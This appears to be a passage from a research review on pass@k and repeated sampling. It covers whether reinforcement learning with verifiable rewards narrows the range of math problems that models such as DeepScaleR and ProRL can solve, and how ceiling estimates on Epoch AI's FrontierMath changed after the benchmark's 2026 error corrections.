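More than half of DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 under the lowest token limit disappeared once the base model had enough tokens to finish. Cutting off the base model's samples had also hidden the crossover. A low limit can also favor the base model. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens cut off 50% of the base model's samples and 61% to 82% of those from two RLVR models, and both RLVR models scored below the base model at every k up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both beat it at k = 1 and neither showed a supported crossover.

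Token limits do not explain the crossings for the four larger SimpleRL-Zoo models, though. In the three Qwen2.5 pairs, fewer than 2% of samples from either model reached the limit.

### Two crossovers on new problems

For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 problems from OlympiadBench, the Chinese college entrance exam, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. Yang fixed the analysis plan before sampling began. Each model generated 128 samples per problem, with up to 32,000 tokens per sample.

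| Trained model | Base Test@1 | Trained Test@1 | D(128) | Where it first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | no crossing |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | no supported loss |

Both models with 1.5 billion parameters had supported crossovers, and neither model with 7 billion did. The base models here had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, unlike the Qwen2.5 and Llama base models in the 2025 experiments. The four trained models also differ in training data and methods, so the table does not show that size caused the difference in crossovers.

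### Controlled runs up to 4,096 samples

To compare training methods, Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 samples and, in one run, a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. The fifth used supervised finetuning on 1,405 written solutions from the same pool of problems. Every model then wrote 256 samples for each of 3,000 new problems, followed by 4,096 new samples for each of the 700 hardest.

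| Training | First k behind the base model | D(4,096) | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 points | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 points | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 points | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 points | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Supervised finetuning | never | +0.80 points | +0.23 to +1.37 |

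All four GRPO runs fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, where they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. Only the run with groups of 8 has a supported crossover. The uncertainty band for its difference from the base model fell entirely below zero at k = 791, then widened to include zero again. The agreement among the four runs is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because all four use the same base model samples, and a lucky batch of those would make every run look worse. The deficits at large k are small next to the gain at k = 1, which was 23 points for the run with groups of 8. Supervised finetuning gained only 12 points at k = 1 but stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

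On-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own samples and a stronger teacher corrects the probability of each token, can also produce a crossover. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained each of four student and teacher pairs on two datasets and tested them on four mathematics contests. The student's score rose at k = 1 but fell at k = 1,024 in 10 of 16 cases with one dataset and in 12 of 16 with the other. On AIME 2024, one student gained 7.8 points at k = 1 and lost 16.7 points, or five problems, at k = 1,024. There were no such reversals on programming or factual questions. All four mathematics teachers had been trained by reinforcement learning, so the students may have learned the pattern from them.

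Ge and colleagues also work out when a crossover must happen. A small change in p changes a problem's pass@k by about

k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × change in p

so a problem's gain or loss keeps its sign at every k, but large k gives much more weight to hard problems. Let G be the average gain in p over the benchmark and L the average loss. If every problem that improved started with p of at least p₊, and every problem that got worse started with p of at most p₋, the trained model falls behind whenever

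G / L < ((1 − p₋) / (1 − p₊))^(k−1)

Suppose the base model's success rate per sample was at least 20% on the problems that improved and at most 1% on those that worsened. Even if the gains are ten times as large as the losses, the trained model has a lower pass@k by the time k reaches 12. A small loss on very hard problems can therefore outweigh a large gain on easier ones.

The evidence supports crossovers for particular models under particular settings, but not a rule that RLVR always lowers pass@k at large k.

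### Counting only sound reasoning

Even when the evidence supports a crossover, the base model may have solved some of its extra problems by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues compare models by CoT-Pass@k, the stricter score that also checks the reasoning. They argue that RLVR does improve a model's reasoning by this measure. Yang lists their position among the main replies to Yue and colleagues.

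Pass@k can rank the same models in opposite orders depending on whether it counts every correct answer or only those reached by sound reasoning. Suppose, with invented rates, that on a hard problem the base model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning in 0.1% of samples and by luck in 0.5%, while the trained model reaches it by sound reasoning in 0.3% and by luck in 0.1%. The base model is then right more often overall (0.6% of samples against 0.4%), even though the trained model reasons soundly to the answer three times as often.

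| Score at k = 256 | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | 78.6% | 64.2% |
| CoT-Pass@k | 22.6% | 53.7% |

Real models behave like this only if training makes lucky answers rarer. The hand checks covered too few AIME problems to show whether it does. Yang also scored final answers, so some of the problems that the trained models no longer solved may be ones that the base model had solved by luck.

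### The problems that a trained model loses

On 33 of the 1,060 new problems, the base model succeeded at least once in 128 samples and DeepScaleR never did. DeepScaleR trailed by 2.0 points at k = 128, which implies that it solved 12 problems the base model never did, since (12 − 33) / 1,060 = −2.0%. ProRL also lost 33 problems and gained 11. Yang calls the lost problems "locked" and attributes the crossovers to them. They made up 2% to 3% of the problems in every model pair that crossed.

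The crossovers disappear when these problems are left out. At k = 128 this has to happen, because the trained model then keeps all the problems it gained over the base model and none of those it lost count against it. A better test is to remove the same number of the hardest problems that the base model solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The crossovers remained in that test.

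Some problems are probably locked by chance. The base model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once in 128 samples. If each sample has a 1/128 chance of being correct on such a problem, another 128 samples from the same model would contain no correct answer 37% of the time. DeepScaleR missed 16 of the 27 (59%), and these make up about half of its locked set. Chance can account for many of these 16.

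Others are real losses. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 samples each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. In an earlier test with 16,000 tokens, 13 of ProRL's 22 locked problems stayed unsolved after 4,352 samples each.

In these results, some problems at any given difficulty improved a lot and a few collapsed, which also contradicts the idea that RLVR simply makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. The base model solved 27 problems once. Those that the trained models still solved were, at the median, about seven times as likely to be solved as before. Yang confirmed the pattern by splitting the samples in half and finding that the same problems did well or badly in both halves.

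If training raises p, the chance that a single sample is correct, on some problems and lowers it on others, pass@k can fall even if the average p does not change. For example, suppose two problems both have p = 10%. If training raises one to 20% and lowers the other to zero, Test@32 drops from 97% to 50%.

Yang then read the models' outputs for the locked problems. More than 99% of the samples finished normally with a properly formatted answer, so the token limit and the answer checker did not cause the failures. For a typical locked problem in the new set, 51% to 58% of the samples gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% for equally hard problems that the model still solved. About half of the time, this was also the base model's most common wrong answer. In one olympiad problem on probability, the reasoning from DeepScaleR or ProRL included the overlap between some regions, as the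 correct solution requires, but then backtracked, and 125 of 128 samples gave 89/125 instead of 179/250.

On nine locked problems, ProRL usually failed even when the researcher gave it the opening of a correct solution by the base model and let it continue. With the first 128 tokens, it never reached the right answer. With the first 4,096, it did so in 17% of samples, but never on five of the nine problems.

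On a small share of problems, a trained model can fail to produce a correct answer that its base model could find, even with thousands of extra samples. This is much narrower than a general loss of reasoning ability, because the trained models solve most problems more often than their base models do and solve a few that the base models missed.

### MATH-Beyond: problems the base model missed

A crossover reflects both gains and losses. To measure only the gains, *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects problems that base models cannot solve in 1,024 samples. Many base models already solve nearly all of MATH500 and AIME 2024 with that many samples, which leaves little room to improve.

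They started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers and no figures. They then dropped every problem that a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters solved in 16 samples, took a random subset of the rest and kept only the problems where o4-mini or GPT-5-Mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reached the listed answer. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters on these. The resulting benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model missed, including 41 that all 11 base models missed. They are ordinary school-competition problems, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

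The expansion rate is the share of the problems missed by a base model that its trained version solves within 1,024 samples.

| Trained model | Training | Problems its base model missed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL-1.5B, first version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL-1.5B, second version | reinforcement learning, longer | 115 | 10% |
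| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | solutions from a stronger model | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | solutions from a stronger model | 116 | 66% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork-OR1 did better than the others because its training encouraged more varied samples. They warn that the comparison with the two Qwen3 models is not like-for-like, since the training differed in many ways.

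The rates include some luck. The base model has a 60% chance of failing a problem with p = 0.05% in all 1,024 samples, and a second batch of 1,024 from the same model would solve it 40% of the time. Part of the 5% to 10% for the small models could come from such problems, without any improvement in p. The researchers recommend estimating the base model's score again before training. Subtracting this baseline from the rate would show how much of it comes from training.

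### Longer training

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argue that RLVR expands the range of problems a model can solve if training lasts long enough and covers varied subjects. The results above give this claim limited support in mathematics. On MATH-Beyond, the second version solved two more problems than the first, and ProRL still had a supported crossover on the 1,060 new problems. Neither test covers the other subjects in ProRL's training. The four controlled GRPO runs do not show the effect of long training either because, as Yang notes, they used 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

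### Giving hard problems more weight

Other researchers changed what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, which is pass@1. *MaxRL*, a 2026 method by Tajwar and colleagues, maximises the average of log p instead, and this turns out to be a mixture of all the pass@k scores. The logarithm has the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

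and each (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k, so raising log p raises a sum in which pass@k has weight 1/k. In practice, a problem's influence on training is proportional to 1/p. A problem with p = 1/8 counts eight times as much as one that is almost always solved. Under GRPO, with a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), very easy problems count as much as very hard ones.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *CurveRL* that a fixed formula ignores the model's success rates on the other problems. Early in training, most problems have a p near zero and get almost the same weight, although some are much closer to being learned than others. Their method sets the weight to f(p) / F(p), where F(p) is the share of recent problems with a success rate of p or lower and f(p) is the density at p. If 40% of recent problems had one right sample in eight and 20% had two, their weights are in the ratio 0.4/0.4 to 0.2/0.6,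 or three to one. The calculation leaves out problems where all the samples were right or all were wrong.

Two Qwen3 base models were trained on about 53,000 problems and tested on AIME, BeyondAIME, two HMMT contests and MATH500. The table gives the averages over these five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@1, pass@64 | Qwen3-4B: pass@1, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.5%, 33.8% | 16.5%, 41.4% |
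| GRPO | 16.1%, 32.6% | 25.1%, 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9%, 37.7% | 26.4%, 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1%, 39.9% | 26.7%, 53.4% |

GRPO reproduced the crossover for the smaller model, but the other two methods avoided it at k = 64. In nine of ten comparisons, CurveRL stayed above the base model up to the largest k tested, which was 1,024 for the smaller model and 512 for the larger. This is the best evidence so far that RLVR can raise both pass@1 and pass@k at large k without solutions from a stronger model.

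The lead over the base model, 6 and 12 points at k = 64, is more convincing than the lead over MaxRL. Several of the contests have only about 30 problems, so small gains there may be noise. Sun and colleagues estimated pass@k by drawing samples with replacement, which biases the estimates slightly downward, but this affects all the methods in the table and should matter little for their ranking. A method of this kind can't learn from a problem on which all eight samples fail.

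### Help with the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues dealt with that limit by adding a few solutions from a stronger model. They drew up to 256 samples per training problem and sorted the problems by how many samples it took to get a right answer. They then picked ten problems that took between 33 and 256 samples and ten that were still unsolved, and finetuned the model on the stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, they tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

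The training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Across all five models, the base versions left a total of 538 problems unsolved in 256 samples. After the training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that the base versions had solved. The training also used a few solutions from the teacher, so the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone.

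However, the base models' scores look too low. One of the five, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, solved 15.2% of MATH500 with a single sample, while a much smaller DeepSeek-R1 model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested solved 84.9%. A tight token limit could produce such a gap, and training that only made solutions shorter would then appear to increase reach. GRPO alone also did better than the full method on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. The result needs to be repeated with a generous token limit.

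Another way to get a training signal from hard problems is to show the model part of the solution. However, *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* reports that when a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with the first half of each solution as a hint, its pass@8 on the same problems was about 27% lower once the hints were removed. The paper's method learns an adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of a hint, and it raised average pass@8 by 2% to 3%. The experiments stop at k = 8, which is too small to tell whether the model can solve problems that its base model could not.

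## 2025 to 2026: repeated runs on FrontierMath

The comparisons of base and trained models concern small open models. For leading models, GSM8K and MATH leave little to measure. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K about two years after the benchmark's release, and that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH in 2024. At that level, a good part of the remaining misses come from errors in the answer key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how many classic science and coding benchmarks also had little left to measure by May 2026.

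Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath as a harder test. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the problems are unpublished, and reviewers check that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Answers are usually large integers or complicated symbolic expressions. A model can run Python code while it works but submits only one answer. None of the six models tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems.

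FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The original version had 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions.

### 32 runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 problems 32 times and published the results in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Burnham meant to use the "high" reasoning setting, but because of a software bug the runs used "medium". Each attempt could use up to a million tokens, ten times Epoch's usual limit at the time.

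| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Pass@k | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

On older benchmarks, pass@k had often grown by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of k. On FrontierMath, GPT-5's gain shrank by about one point with each doubling. Had it stayed at the initial 5.4 points, GPT-5 would have reached 56% after 32 runs. Burnham extended the shrinking pattern, which gives a gain of half a point for the next doubling and none after that, and concluded that GPT-5 (medium) would probably level off below 50%.

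As a check, Burnham drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. The check is limited because it excluded the 31 problems that GPT-5 had missed but another model had solved, which were the most likely to be solved with more attempts. Also, even if about 30 of the 125 were solvable within 100 more attempts, a random ten would include none of them about 5% of the time.

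Burnham acknowledges that no such experiment can distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts and needs about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once. Burnham would still count that problem as within reach.

### Adding runs from other models

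Epoch AI also had results from other models, 127 runs in all. Burnham counted every problem that any model had solved in any run, which came to 165 of 290 problems (57%), and called the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink".

This is a union over models, and it measures something different from pass@k, which describes a single model. In a union, each model j has its own success probability p_j on a problem and its own number of runs n_j, and the chance that someone solves the problem is

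1 − Π_j (1 − p_j)^(n_j)

Suppose one model solves problem E with probability 0.3 per run and never solves F, while another solves F with probability 0.3 and never solves E. Sixteen runs of either model solve at most half of this two-problem benchmark, but eight runs of each solve 94% of it on average. If both models can solve only E, mixing them adds nothing. The union of solved problems therefore depends on which models people ran and how many times. It never shrinks as people add results, and it may include more problems than any single model can solve.

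| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 problems |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Models on Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Various experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

The models mostly solved the same problems. At least one of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved 152 problems, or 52%. If their successes had been independent, that share would have been about 73%. ChatGPT Agent solved the most problems that no other model solved, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

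### From 57% to "less than 70%"

Burnham then estimated how far the union would rise if Epoch AI kept rerunning all these models. The extrapolation above gave GPT-5 less than one more point. ChatGPT Agent's gains had fallen from 6.9 to 4.0 points per doubling, and if they kept falling by about a point each time, they would add another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points. Burnham assumed that the two models would solve entirely different new problems, which would add 7 points and bring the union to 64%. The other models had no curve to extend, so Burnham allowed them together the same 6 points as ChatGPT Agent, for a total of 70%. Another 10% of the problems might contain errors, and the remaining 20% were probably out of reach.

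Burnham called this "guesswork territory", and the result depends heavily on how the gains shrink. They might fall by a constant proportion with each doubling instead of a constant number of points, as happens when a pass@k curve approaches its ceiling as a power law. GPT-5's gains fell by about 27% per doubling on average. If that continued indefinitely, GPT-5 would gain another 4 points and have a ceiling of about 50%, close to Burnham's figure. ChatGPT Agent's gains fell by only about 17% per doubling, which would add 20 points instead of 6. Repeating Burnham's sum with these numbers gives 57 + 4 + 20 + 20, which is more than 100%, so the sum gives no useful ceiling. The evidence for a plateau is good for GPT-5 (medium) but much weaker for the models as a group.

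### Tier 4, one model after another

Epoch AI's results on the 48 private Tier 4 problems show how such a union changed as new models came out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the ChatGPT web app and six in Epoch's own software. Four were the same, so it solved eight in total, which is only roughly a pass@2 because the two runs used different prompts and tools. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report the next two records.

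| Model | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved by any model to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 (13%) | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2 | 8 (17%) | 9 (19%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 15 (31%) | 17 (35%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 (38%) | |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 10 | 18 (38%) | 20 (42%) |

Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 of the problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those (85%) and four of the other 35 (11%), so the earlier results were a good guide to which problems it would solve. They did not limit its score, however, since it solved 15 problems in one run, more than all earlier models combined.

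The same happened on Tiers 1 to 3, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% in one run, more than GPT-5 (medium) had solved in 32 runs. Some solutions used methods the problem writers had not intended. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems, judged GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about.

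### One correct answer in eleven attempts

One of the ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, which Naskręcki wrote up with the help of Claude Code, compares eleven independent attempts at the problem. The answer must be an exact large integer, and the official solution has seven steps.

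All eleven attempts found at least part of the first two steps, but only the successful one completed the last, which uses a symmetry to cancel most of the calculation. Naskręcki scored each attempt out of seven, and the ten failures averaged 2.2, with a best score of 4.5. These scores are rough, because some don't match the step-by-step table in the same report. Two failed attempts gave zero as the answer. Three others extrapolated from small cases and came out 6.4% to 6.8% too high, which still counted as failure because the answer must be exact. In the successful attempt, the model submitted code and called its result "our best guess", so its stated confidence would not have distinguished this attempt from the other ten.

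One success in eleven suggests a p of about 9%, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.2% to 41%. When a problem has several steps, a modest improvement at each one can change p a great deal. If seven steps were equally hard and independent, a p of 9% would mean that the model got each step right 71% of the time. A successor that got each step right 90% of the time would have a p of 48%. If a problem had ten such steps and GPT-5 got each right 50% of the time, it would almost certainly fail in all 32 runs, while a model at 80% per step would have a p of 11%. Such gains can raise a new model's score above the level where its predecessor's curve flattens out. Real steps differ in difficulty, as Naskręcki's last one did, so a model may also need an idea that its predecessor hardly ever produced.

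### Scores after the correction

In 2025, Burnham set aside 10% of the problems for possible errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. On 12 June it released version 2, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4. The corrected and removed problems make up 42% of the original 350.

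A wrong reference answer usually keeps a problem unsolved at every k, so if a third of the answers had been wrong, even a perfect model would have levelled off near 67%. Part of the plateau in the 2025 runs may therefore have come from errors in the benchmark. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

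By September 2026, leading models had solved most of the corrected Tier 4 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. Each figure is the model's best score at any effort setting. Tier 4 is harder than Tiers 1 to 3, so GPT-6 Astra has very probably passed 70% on those tiers as well.

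The correction explains only part of the rise on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems on the old version. Even if all 18 stayed in the set unchanged and it would also have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 30 of 41 (73%), ten fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Models up to GPT-5.4 had solved 20 problems between them, so GPT-6 Astra solved at least 20 that none of them had. Epoch had corrected at most 12 of those, so at least eight were unchanged.

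The same reasoning gives no useful limit for Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in those tiers, almost as many as the 125 that no run had solved in 2025. The two groups cannot be identical, because a model can get a flawed problem right, but they could overlap heavily. The difference between a version 2 score and the 46% or 57% from 2025 therefore does not measure how much the models improved.

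### Using pass@k to forecast a later model

The 70% estimate applied to the models of October 2025, so a higher score by a later model does not refute it. Burnham expected progress and cited an Epoch AI projection that a single run would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Milletarì and Kundu note that changing either the system or the tasks can change the spread of success probabilities. Both the models and the FrontierMath problems changed between 2025 and late 2026.

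A model's pass@k before further training does not bound its pass@k afterward. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching for information. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original's best in sixteen. The trained model also solved some questions that the original had failed in all sixteen attempts, even though the training set excluded all such questions, but sixteen failures are only weak evidence that the original could not solve them.

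Pass@k can help predict the results of later training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at several stages of its initial training. Versions with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and the paper suggests using the score to test whether reinforcement learning will help, since the test takes little compute. The score forecasts only how versions of the same model will rank. A new commercial model may have had different initial training, which changes the behaviours that later training can build on, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes.

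For predicting which problems a model will improve on with training, results from other trained models may be more useful than the base model's own samples. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) drew mostly 256 samples per problem from two base models with 1.5 billion parameters, and studied problems they solved in fewer than about one in ten samples. Independent reinforcement learning runs tended to improve results on the same problems. Results from models others had already trained predicted these gains better than signals available before training. Some of the gains were simple repairs, because one of the base models often failed to end with a properly marked final answer.

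GPT-5.2 Pro was about seven times as likely to solve a FrontierMath problem that another model had already solved as one that no model had solved. Burnham had proposed using this distinction to judge progress, with gains on previously solved problems counting as better reliability and gains on the others as new ability. By that measure, 11 of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 Tier 4 solutions were gains in reliability and four were gains in ability.
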